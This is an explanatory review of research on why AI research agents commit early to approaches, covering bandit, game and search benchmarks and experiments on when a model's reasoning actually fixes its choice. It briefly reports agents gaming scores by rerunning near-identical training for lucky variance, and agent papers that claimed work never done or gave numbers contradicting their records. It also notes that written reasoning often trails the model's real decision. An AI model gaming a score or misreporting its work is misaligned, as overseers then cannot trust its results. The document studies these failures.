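The TabPFN agent considered more approaches, six in total, but rejected them all within the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It argued that no alarm of the requested kind could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result.

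The agent kept that negative conclusion and carefully revised its paper through ten rounds of review. When a repeat of the experiments on a second model seemed to reverse the finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. But it never resumed its search for an alarm that worked.

Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar sequence in both runs. The agent first tests its most ambitious hypothesis on a small or artificial dataset. When the test fails, it drops that hypothesis for a less ambitious one, and it ends up with its weakest idea. Africa noticed this during the personas run, writing that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

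Small tests do particular harm in this sequence because they often miss real effects. If an idea works but a quick test has only a 30 percent chance of showing it, an agent that runs the test once will drop the idea seven times in ten. The weaker the tests are, the more often they will seem to support a claim that nothing works, so an agent that tests its ideas this way will tend to end up with a paper reporting negative results.

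Artificial data can also make an approach look better than it is. The TabPFN agent made artificial changes to real datasets, and used data with real-world changes only in its last experiments. It had proposed, as a fallback, an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. The alarm's AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.76 on the artificial changes but only 0.60 on the real ones.

Still, the TabPFN run is a less clear case of early commitment than the personas run. Nguyen, drawing on experience in the field, wrote in the review that the internal signals the agent had tested don't work, so the agent was right to drop them, even though it had little evidence. Its mistake was to conclude from a few failures that nothing could work, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. Whether it should have kept looking depends on whether there was something to find, and outsiders couldn't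 check that because the original TabPFN paper was not yet public when the study came out.

### Why the exploration gate did not help

Agents had explored too little in pilot runs, so the researchers added a "gate" that prevented the agent from starting to write its paper for the first 48 hours. But a subagent could waive this rule by rating the exploration as sufficient.

In the personas run, the subagent approved the exploration at the first request. In the TabPFN run, it refused twice before agreeing, which pushed the exploration phase into the second day. The agent still committed to its main finding 40 hours ahead of its own schedule.

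The TabPFN run suggests that removing the waiver might not be enough to prevent early commitment. That agent had rejected all six approaches by hour 14, and although the subagent's two refusals gave it more time, it did not add a seventh. The gate controlled when the agent could write, and an agent that has made up its mind can spend the wait collecting support for its decision. A rule requiring the agent to test every method on its own list on the same data would have been harder to satisfy by collecting such support. But it would have changed little for the TabPFN agent, which had already exhausted its list.

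Cong Lu, who helped create AI Scientist, an earlier system for automating research, thinks the agents had too little structure. Lu argues in a *Nature* news story, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), that a more restrictive harness would easily solve some of the problems. That is plausible for the skipped methods and the broken page limits. Kirgis and colleagues did try to improve the scaffold, partly by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of the pilots and asking it to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 repeated the agents' mistake by rewriting rules throughout the scaffold based on a single sample.

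Forgetting may also have contributed. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them. A bug in OpenClaw also crashed the sessions 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context at each restart. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because the failures were alike in both runs. Two runs are weak evidence, but the agent with more restarts also explored for longer.

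### Responding to criticism with caveats

An agent whose drafts are repeatedly rejected should ask whether its approach is wrong. The referee subagent rejected all four drafts it saw of the personas paper and all ten drafts of the TabPFN paper, each of which scored 4 out of 10. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

The referee had found the right problems, including Nguyen's main complaint that a null result over six hand-designed statistics didn't establish that no advantage existed. But the agents didn't treat this objection as more urgent than the minor points around it. The referee's last review of the personas paper listed 20 weaknesses, while Africa's listed seven. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside AI reviewing tool, also gave the agents an excuse to carry on by recommending acceptance of both papers. Both agents gave this verdict too much weight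 and cited it in their final reports.

Starting again was technically easy, since either agent could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing about the failed approaches. Both routinely used subagents for other work but rarely for this. However, the task required a paper and gave the agents no option to abstain, so an agent that had found nothing could only report the negative result at length or keep searching with no guarantee of success. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this requirement may have led the TabPFN agent to write a negative paper. But it can't explain why the personas agent ignored two of its methods in the first five hours, when it already had a positive result.

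### Lock-in or a lack of ideas

The study's coauthors disagree about why the agents didn't change direction. Some blame poor judgement or a lack of creativity. Others blame epistemic lock-in, in which an agent can no longer make good use of evidence against a position it has taken.

The disagreement affects whether these runs count as early commitment. Another 30 hours of exploration would help little if the agent had run out of ideas, so settling was not a mistake in that case. The extra time could help a lot if the agent was locked into its approach and something made it look for alternatives.

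A lack of creativity can't fully explain the personas run, because the agent's own list included two methods it hadn't tried. It might explain the TabPFN run, where everything on the list had failed. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that even several more weeks would not have led the agents to a positive result. If they are right, the agents' main problem was finding new ideas, and a longer exploration phase would mostly have led to more tests of the old ones.

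### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check that OpenClaw wasn't the cause, the researchers gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for coding agents, with the same time and model budget. Whenever the agent stopped with budget remaining, the scaffold had another instance of GPT-5.6 Sol review the paper and then restarted the agent.

This agent spent most of its time trying different hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate only after using most of its $3,000. That left a few hundred dollars for writing, enough for a couple of drafts. The paper had underpowered experiments, misformatted figures, no appendices and no novel contribution. The agent's one improvement over its predecessor was that it found and used a dataset with real-world changes.

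| | Personas, Opus 4.8 | TabPFN, Opus 4.8 | TabPFN, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | One of three methods, in 5 hours | Six approaches rejected within 14 hours | Most of a run of just over two days |
| Model use, out of $3,000 | $1,130 | $1,235 | $3,000 |
| GPU rental | $392 of $500 | $69 of $100 | Not reported |
| Grade from the original researchers | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | None reported |

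Kirgis and colleagues say that the rerun reproduced nearly all the failures they had identified. It did reproduce the weak experiments and the poor use of the budget, but not the timing of the commitment. On the same question, the first system committed too early, with most of its model budget unspent, while the second was still comparing hypotheses when it should have been testing one properly.

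GPT-5.6 Sol explored for longer than its budget allowed. It spent that budget about seven times as fast as Opus 4.8, probably in part because its "ultra" setting coordinates several agents at once. More than a day of exploration is not much in a six-day project, but at that rate of spending it left no money for the rest of the work. Possibly none of its hypotheses deserved scaling up, in which case the project would still have failed if it had moved on sooner, but with more thorough testing.

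The unspent money in the OpenClaw runs also needs careful interpretation. Those agents left about 60 percent of their model budgets unused, but they used 78 and 69 percent of their GPU budgets and nearly all of the clock time. By the end, the TabPFN agent could have afforded much more reading and reasoning, but the $31 it had left for experiments would not have covered a large new round of tests. It presumably had far more money and time left at hour 14. The restart loop in Codex also made unspent money much less likely, so the difference in spending partly reflects the scaffold.

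### What five runs can support

Besides these three runs, the study includes two pilots in which Opus 4.8 worked on the same questions without reasoning. The pilot agents failed in the same ways, skimmed the literature, and returned unreadable papers within a few days. The researchers didn't think these papers were good enough to send to Africa and Nguyen, so only the team itself judged them to be worse. More private reasoning seems to have improved the papers without eliminating the early commitment. But the team also revised the scaffold between the pilots and the main runs, including by adding the gate, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

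None of the five runs shows that an agent does better if it explores for longer. Showing that early commitment caused the low grades would require runs that differed only in how long the agent explored, but the rerun changed the model and the scaffold too. Both reviewers also objected to the writing, which a different research direction would not have fixed.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had a competing answer to the same question. In an aside not meant for the formal review, Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent that had found a good but different direction might have drawn the same complaint. But many of the objections don't depend on taste. For example, Nguyen pointed out that the TabPFN paper describes its alarm in two incompatible ways. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit,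 which would have led to rejection without review.

The core team discloses that some of its members are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to start improving itself at a runaway pace any time soon. The team had to use judgement to interpret long logs, and before seeing any results, ten of twelve collaborators predicted that the agents would take shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't. That expectation could have made the readers of the logs quicker to see shortcuts. But nine of eleven also expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, and this didn't happen, so the findings don't simply match the predictions.

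### Tests with newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but they do not appear to have published results as of early December 2026. Fable 5 would be an awkward test case because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

The closest later evidence is in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The paper describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

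Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human technique during training. Astra built on a partial version of it and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it, got several negative results, and gave up. We know that the method Fable 5.1 abandoned works, but we don't know whether the six approaches in the TabPFN run do. Fable 5.1 may have made a mistake in its code, in which case its negative results came from the code and were misleading about the method. That would be similar to the personas run, where the agent gave up a claim after testing it with poor data.

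Sol and Fable 5 also used some of their GPU time to rerun nearly identical training so that random variation would raise their scores. These reruns can't show which approach is better, so they don't count as exploration. Kirgis and colleagues found nothing similar, perhaps because their agents had no single score to raise.

A larger study shows why a bad paper alone is poor evidence of early commitment. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The agents received a research direction along with each problem, so they had much less opportunity to commit to the wrong one. Even so, none of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

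One piece of supporting evidence from the original study is already out of date. Kirgis and colleagues pointed to a complex board game at which Opus 4.8 and other leading models failed to improve even after 30 attempts with written notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 now improve substantially within ten attempts. Those models may also respond better to a string of rejections, but the game starts afresh with each attempt, whereas the research agents would have had to decide to start over.

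## Early commitment in games and search tasks with a measurable best strategy

The personas agent left two of its three methods untested, and nobody knows whether either would have worked. In a small game, researchers set the value of every option, so they can calculate what an agent lost by settling early. They usually report this loss as regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what the best option would have earned over the same rounds. They can also run a simple algorithm on the same game to see how well an agent could have done with the same information.

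An agent may score low because it reasoned too little about its options, tried too few of them, or made poor use of what it learned from its trials, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Choosing between two peers

The simplest such game is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks from a few options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, the agent had to pass each arithmetic question to one of two simulated peers. Peer A was right 60 percent of the time and peer B 50 percent. Before each of the 50 rounds, the agent saw how often it had asked each peer and how often each had been right. The prompt also included a note that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored.

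Across 30 runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to direct nearly all their questions to either peer A or peer B. GPT-5 spread its choices somewhat more widely than the others but still often settled on one peer.

The researchers compared the models with UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), a standard rule for exploring. At round $t$, it picks the peer $i$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i(t) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i(t)}}$$

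Here $\hat{\mu}_i(t)$ is the peer's success rate so far, $n_i(t)$ is the number of times the agent has asked it, and $c$ controls how much the rule explores (1 in this experiment). The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent asks a peer more often. Suppose that after ten rounds, A has answered six of nine questions correctly and B has failed its only question. A scores 0.67 + 0.51 = 1.18 and B scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the agent asks B again. An agent that always chose the peer with the better record would never return to B, even if that one failure was bad luck.

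The 60–50 version is weak evidence that settling early hurts performance. An agent that picks a peer at random and never switches gets, on average, only 2.5 fewer correct answers over 50 rounds than one that always asks the better peer. The difference between the peers is also hard to detect. If the agent asked each peer 25 times, the better peer would have the better record only about three times in four.

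The failure is clearer in other versions. When A was right only 10 percent of the time and B 50 percent, Qwen2.5-7B still often gave A nearly every question, which means about 20 fewer correct answers. In another test, ten agents each held different documents, and the agent with the relevant ones changed from question to question. Agents that chose their own partners often stuck with one, and did worse than agents with random partners.

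A follow-up with Qwen2.5-7B, in which the two peers had success rates of 60 and 40 percent, helps explain the failure. The researchers counted a run as locked in if the agent chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Help given to the agent | Locked onto the worse peer | Regret (correct answers lost) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the usual prompt | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| The UCB formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
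| UCB scores from a calculator | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB1 chooses without the model | 0% | 9.8 |

These runs presumably lasted more than 50 rounds. In 50 rounds, an agent could lose at most 10 answers. Without help, the agent ended up with the worse peer half the time, the same rate as if it had picked one at random and never switched. The formula more than halved that rate, so part of the problem was too little exploration. The calculator brought it to zero, which suggests that the model also struggled to work out the scores. But this result comes from one small model, and the researchers didn't run the same check on GPT-5.

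### Labels that suggest an answer

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found much better exploration in a game with three options. In their main results, each option paid the same amount every time, so one try was enough to learn its value. When the options had meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB1. All three had a regret of around 0.15, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). OLMo 3.1 32B explored less and had a regret of 0.29 to 0.47.

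When the researchers labelled the worst option "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the game, while Gemini's was at most 0.27. Gemini's regret was higher (0.56) when it had to recommend clothes and the misleading labels were items that seemed to suit the customer. With accurate labels, committing at once gave Qwen almost no regret, and it beat UCB1. As in the three-approach job, early commitment works well if the first guess is reliable.

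The models also explored more when the payoffs were negative, even though the gaps between the options were the same. In research, a basic positive result like the personas agent's might similarly give an agent little reason to look further. That is speculative, and the main comparisons had only ten runs per condition.

### Exploring among thousands of combinations

A research agent has far more than three options, and it can't try them all. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) studied a game closer to that situation, Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements in pairs to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything.

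In 500 attempts, o1 found 177 elements on average, compared with 42 for people, 35 for GPT-4o, 25 for Llama 3.1 70B and 9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The human average came from a dataset of 29,493 players.

The researchers then estimated how much two preferences guided each player's choices. The first was uncertainty, a preference for elements the player had rarely used, which they measured with a formula much like the UCB bonus. The second was empowerment, a preference for elements likely to lead to many more. "Human", for example, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People and o1 used both, while the other models largely ignored empowerment. Making those models' outputs more random led them to try more new pairs, but most of the pairs failed, so exploring more helped them little without better ideas about what to try. GPT-4o also made poor use of what it had learned, repeating pairs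 it had already tried even though the prompt included its full history.

The claim in the paper's title, that models "think too fast", rests partly on an analysis of the layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Information about the model's choice was strongest in layer 1, information about uncertainty in layer 2, and information about empowerment in layer 72. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model has already decided before it processes empowerment, but their own intervention counts against this. When they switched off the feature most closely associated with empowerment, the model relied on empowerment even less, so information from that late layer must still have been affecting its choices.

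The comparison between models is better evidence of too little reasoning. The two best-performing models tested, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, and R1 came close to the human average. But these two differ from the others in more than reasoning. Recipes for the game are also available online, so o1 may have remembered some of them. A prompt that told GPT-4o to reason step by step and avoid repeats raised its average to 43 elements, about the same as people, but with so few runs the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

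### Working out hidden rules

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can discover how an unfamiliar system works. In Turn On Lights, each light responds only when certain others are on or off, and the agent has to turn them all on without knowing these conditions. In AI Trading, daily news predicts share prices through a hidden formula. In Energy Dispatch, wind and solar power vary in hidden cycles, and in Repo System, the agent has to find software packages that work together. Each environment had 30 tasks, with a limit of 200 steps for Turn On Lights and 120 for the others.

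Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best model overall. The table gives success rates, except for AI Trading, where it gives average profit.

| Environment | People | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn On Lights | 81.7% | 44.2% | 100% |
| AI Trading | 92.6% | 67.7% | 135.5% |
| Energy Dispatch | 25.0% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Repo System | 77.5% | 65.8% | 96.7% |

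In three of the four environments, the model did far better once it knew the rules. It could evidently plan well enough to solve the lights, but often failed to discover the conditions. In the fourth, Energy Dispatch, knowing the rules did not help, and the model succeeded slightly more often than people.

Xu and colleagues also read 47 of this model's failed runs and labelled what went wrong. They found limited exploration in 38, meaning that the agent settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives systematically. Memory problems appeared in 27, repetition of failed actions in 13, and an inability to plan in only two. A run could have several labels, and at least 18 had both limited exploration and memory problems, so we can't tell from these counts how many runs failed because of exploration alone.

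A more serious problem is that the 47 runs include no successes. Someone who knows a run failed will look for a reason. Successful agents may have skipped tests too, just as search loops were common in both the successful and failed runs of the coding agents.

In one small comparison, the researchers examined 16 lights problems that Gemini solved on some attempts but not others. They attribute the difference between successful and failed attempts mainly to unstable exploration. For example, light 3 might work only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent that turns on light 2 and then light 3 may conclude that only light 2 matters. This is a mistake in reasoning as well as exploration, because the agent drew a general rule from a single trial. Trying light 3 again with light 1 on would have exposed the error.

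Gemini's shortfall in AI Trading had a different cause. It made poor use of the price and news data, though it had no tool for doing the calculations. The agent sees this data every day whether or not it trades, so it can learn the formula without taking any risks. Simple scripts that estimated the formula from the data earned between 182 and 197 percent, nearly three times Gemini's profit. Starting early did no harm, since a script that began trading on the third day earned 197 percent and one that waited until it had enough data earned 192 percent.

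On the lights task, gpt-oss-120b also did better with more reasoning, succeeding 7.5 percent of the time at low effort, 16.7 percent at medium and 27.5 percent at high. The evidence about memory is weaker. Cutting the history in Repo System from 200 turns to 100 raised Gemini's success rate from 65.8 to 76.7 percent, but some of that gain may be chance. A run there lasts at most 120 steps, so histories of 150 and 200 turns should have contained the same information, yet their success rates differed by four points.

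### Agents that gather information first

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, found agents that investigated before they acted. The agents had to collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door, but could see only the area near them. An agent could spend energy to see further (SCAN) or to reveal hidden cells nearby (MEASURE). It could also interact with objects whose effects it didn't know.

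The researchers calculated how often each model took each kind of action at each step of an episode. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps, and then mainly moved. GPT-5 mini gathered the most information at the start, and in separate tests it measured more often when more of the grid was hidden. Qwen3-235B spent its early steps interacting with objects and almost never succeeded.

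This is evidence that language-model agents don't always commit at once. The prompt may have encouraged them to explore, since it included an instruction to "act robustly under uncertainty" and a warning that observations might be wrong. But the prompt in the delegation task also encouraged exploration, and those agents still settled early. One difference is that the grid had specific actions for gathering information, while the delegation agents could learn about a peer only by giving it a question and risking a wrong answer.

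The action profiles don't show whether the agents gathered enough information, because the researchers had no best strategy to compare them with and the four stronger models succeeded in only 22 to 50 percent of episodes, depending on the model and grid size. GPT-5 mini's successful runs were the shortest, but it usually succeeded less often than the others. The grid also changed every 25 steps, so an agent that stopped scanning early may have used its first observations well but explored too little afterwards, and therefore relied on outdated information.

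Some agents keep gathering information for too long. In *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), a search agent called SLEUTH kept a list of possible answers and its confidence in each. In 24.7 percent of runs it used all 20 turns without answering, and in 92 percent of those runs the correct answer was already in its history. Reminding it at turn 14 to commit to an answer raised the share of correct answers from 49.1 to 53.1 percent, but a reminder at turn 6 reduced accuracy.

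In many of these runs, the agent had explored enough but didn't use what it had found. Even so, the gain was modest. If SLEUTH had answered the timed-out questions as accurately as the others, it would have got about 65 percent right. Those questions were probably harder, though, and the agent may not have recognised the answer even when it appeared in the search results.

### Results with newer models

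*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing chemistry and biology experiments whose results were already recorded. The models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their reasoning traces but mostly proposed experiments similar to ones they had already seen. Turning reasoning on strengthened this tendency, and instructing the models to explore had no effect.

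The researchers then removed the past results from the prompt and let the agent learn from them only through a statistical tool. The agent then explored about as much as a standard algorithm designed to explore, which suggests that the list of past results had been limiting its exploration. The models also revised their beliefs too much in response to new data, rather than clinging to their original ones. This was especially true after the first batch, and the delegation agents seem to have done much the same after a few early answers. But Akke and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in results when the agent explored more, so they haven't shown that its narrower search hurt its results.

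The most recent models do much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, says that people can solve all the games. The scoring penalises agents that need more actions than people do. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

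Some of that apparent failure to explore came from the scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next and condense long histories. No leading model had passed the first level of that game under the official scaffold. OdysseyArena's standard prompts also left out the agent's earlier reasoning, which may have caused some of the failures that its researchers attributed to exploration or memory.

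Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the model scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own. With OpenAI's scaffold, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected AI to need substantially more exploration than people, even in games it could solve. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7, but several smaller models remained below 6 percent.

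Poor exploration is therefore not a fixed limitation of language models. But an agent in these games can tell that it hasn't finished because it is still on the same level, a sign it wouldn't have with an open-ended goal.

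## Whether an agent's reasoning changes what it does

If an agent settles on an option early but keeps writing, the same run could count as evidence that it planned too much, judging by its token count, and too little, judging by its choices.

To find out whether an agent's reasoning changes what it does, we need to know when the agent chose. Its written reasoning doesn't reliably show this, because a model can write about alternatives after it has effectively chosen, or name an option long before it prefers it. Several teams have therefore interrupted or edited a model's reasoning and looked at what it did next.

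### Forcing an action partway through

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. It could see the whole grid but had no record of its earlier moves, so before each move it reasoned afresh about whether to go left, right, up or down.

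The researchers cut off each stretch of reasoning at up to 80 points, usually 20 tokens apart. At each point they added text that made the model answer immediately, and they recorded the probability it gave to each move. The most probable move is the agent's preferred action at that point. The agent has settled at the earliest point after which this preference never changes:

$$k^{com} = \min\{k : \hat{a}_{k'} = \hat{a}_k \text{ for all } k' \ge k\}$$

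Here $k$ numbers the points, $\hat{a}_k$ is the preferred action at point $k$, and $k'$ is any point from $k$ onwards. If the preferred actions at seven points are up, left, left, up, right, right and right, the agent settled on right at the fifth point.

Over 1,276 decisions, the agent's preference changed 6.0 times on average and settled a median of 49 percent of the way through the reasoning, with a median of 524 tokens left. In 753 decisions, the researchers could find the sentence in which the model stated its choice. The preference had nearly always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens, so someone reading along would have thought the agent was still undecided.

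Some of this early settling came from a habit of moving right. The model already favoured that move before any reasoning, and the decisions that ended in a move right settled earliest, at a median of 39 percent.

The model's reasoning before the settling point did affect its choices, and improved them overall. In a subset of 46 decisions, the researchers counted 182 changes from a worse move to one of the best available, and 161 in the opposite direction. If those counts cover the reasoning from beginning to end, 21 more of the 46 decisions ended on a best move than started on one.

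An agent can settle on an action halfway through its reasoning and keep writing. It is harder to tell whether it settled too early, because that depends on how often it settled on a bad move that more thought would have corrected. The agent's preferred action was among the best available at 76.7 percent of the points tested, but this figure combines points from before and after it settled.

### What the agent does after it has settled

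The remaining half of the reasoning did more than repeat the answer. Okcu and colleagues had a model label about 141,000 sentences by their function. After the agent settled on an answer, the share of sentences describing the grid fell from 68 to 29 percent, and the share working on the solution rose from 25 to 45 percent. Both changes were larger than the normal progress of the reasoning would explain.

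Words related to checking also became 3.7 times as frequent. But we don't know how much of the second half was checking, because the model's labels for that category were unreliable. In a sample that the researchers labelled themselves, only 32 percent of the sentences that the model had labelled as checking belonged there.

Checking can be worthwhile even when it doesn't change the answer. A check that confirms the agent's choice leaves its preference unchanged, so on this measure it looks the same as idle repetition. The agent also can't know that its preference has settled, since the researchers could identify that point only by looking back. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference had an 8.9 percent chance of changing at least once more.

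Later text could still change the action. In one experiment, the researchers added a sentence calling for a double-check and asserting that the model's second-favourite move was correct. They report results for 201 cases in which the model did not eventually make that move. The added sentence changed the model's preference in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases where the probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6 percent of cases.

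An agent that found a mistake in the second half of its reasoning would therefore probably have acted on it. However, the added sentence stated a conclusion outright just before the model had to answer, and a real check might produce a less decisive conclusion.

The researchers also paired the grid from one decision with the reasoning from another. The model usually followed the reasoning, giving the move that fitted it a probability of 60 to 67 percent and the move it had originally chosen for that grid only 13 to 17 percent.

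It is less clear why the agent's preference changed. As it reasoned, the researchers asked it simple questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Only 14 of 682 changes in preference coincided with a change in whether its answers were correct. In three cases, the agent correctly reported a wall but still walked into it.

The "belief-action gap" in the paper's title is the value an agent loses by not choosing the move that is best according to its own beliefs. The researchers estimate that reasoning reduced this gap from 0.467 to 0.268. Their estimate relies on a model of the agent's preferences that predicted only 45 percent of its moves after reasoning, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

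### Questions with one right answer

Similar experiments on exam questions better show how much the later reasoning contributes. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) cut off models' reasoning after each sentence to find the one that raised the model's confidence most, which it calls the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, the model in the grid study, the boundary came after 43 to 68 percent of the tokens, depending on the set of questions. For Google's gemma-4-26B, it came after only 13 to 23 percent.

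The researchers then trained a small classifier to detect the boundary from the model's internal activity. Stopping the model there cut its reasoning by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy. On these questions, most of the later reasoning was over-planning, because it hardly improved the answers.

Scalena and colleagues go further and call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. In one of their tests, which compares unlike cases, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs when they altered 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95 percent when they altered 20 percent of those after it.

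But in the first case the researchers had also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no intact reasoning to use, whereas in the second case it could still read the whole first part. When they altered half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28 percent of runs, which is a lot for text that is supposed to have little effect.

How early a model settles on an answer also depends on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On the easier set, which mostly required recall, they could predict the model's final answer from its internal activity almost from the start. A second model, which read only the written reasoning, needed much more of it to predict the answer. On graduate-level science questions, both methods began near chance and improved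 gradually, which suggests that the models were working out the answer as they wrote.

Stopping early saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on the easier set and 30 percent on the harder one. Choosing a strategy for an open-ended goal is probably more like the harder set, so we shouldn't assume that half of an agent's reasoning about strategy is wasted.

Both teams also looked at phrases that suggest second thoughts. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the model's confidence shifted a lot, but not reliably at the moment of the shift. Scalena and colleagues found many such phrases after the boundary, where the answer no longer changed. These phrases suggest that a question was hard for the model, but they are poor evidence that it is changing its mind as it writes them.

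### Looking ahead in a board game

An agent may also write about the distant consequences of an option without using them to choose. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), using four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. They ran a tournament among 27 models and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read.

For each turn, GPT-5 converted the model's reasoning into a search tree, which lists the moves the model considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on. The researchers checked 140 of these trees against trees a person drew by hand. Three quarters matched exactly, and most of the others differed by one move.

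The researchers then tested how well different ways of using the tree predicted the model's move. They scored each position $s$ with a function $h(s)$ that counts patterns such as three pieces in a row. One of their models combines this score with the value of the positions further down the tree. When the opponent is to move, the value is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

where $s'$ is any position that the opponent could reach next, among those in the tree. When it is the model's own turn, a maximum replaces the minimum. At the end of a line, $V(s) = h(s)$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight the player gives to looking ahead.

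Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to 1. Move B leads to a position worth 3, and the reply doesn't change that. The value of A is then $5 - 4\gamma$ and the value of B is 3. A player who ignores the reply ($\gamma = 0$) chooses A, while a player with $\gamma$ above 0.5 chooses B.

The best-fitting $\gamma$ was close to zero for all 13 models with enough data. The models wrote out replies and counter-replies, but their moves were easiest to predict from the position immediately after each candidate move. With a more general scoring function, $\gamma$ was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so a few models may give later moves some weight.

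Earlier research on people playing the same game found the opposite, that a model that looks ahead predicts their moves better than one that doesn't. People seem to look four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and experts look further than beginners. The language models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average. These numbers aren't fully comparable, because Chen and colleagues counted moves in written reasoning, while the earlier researchers inferred people's depth from their play. A language model may also look ahead without writing it down.

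The team also deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 percent of turns, depending on the model. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in at most 1.2 percent. When the team then restored only the paragraphs about the chosen move that mentioned no later moves, the choice changed in 2.5 to 4.5 percent of turns. Restoring the paragraphs about later moves as well made almost no further difference.

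This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the choice, but weaker evidence that looking ahead had no effect. The paragraphs the researchers put back could include a verdict on the move, such as that it looked strong. The model may have reached that verdict by considering the opponent's replies, and deleting the replies afterwards doesn't remove their influence on the verdict.

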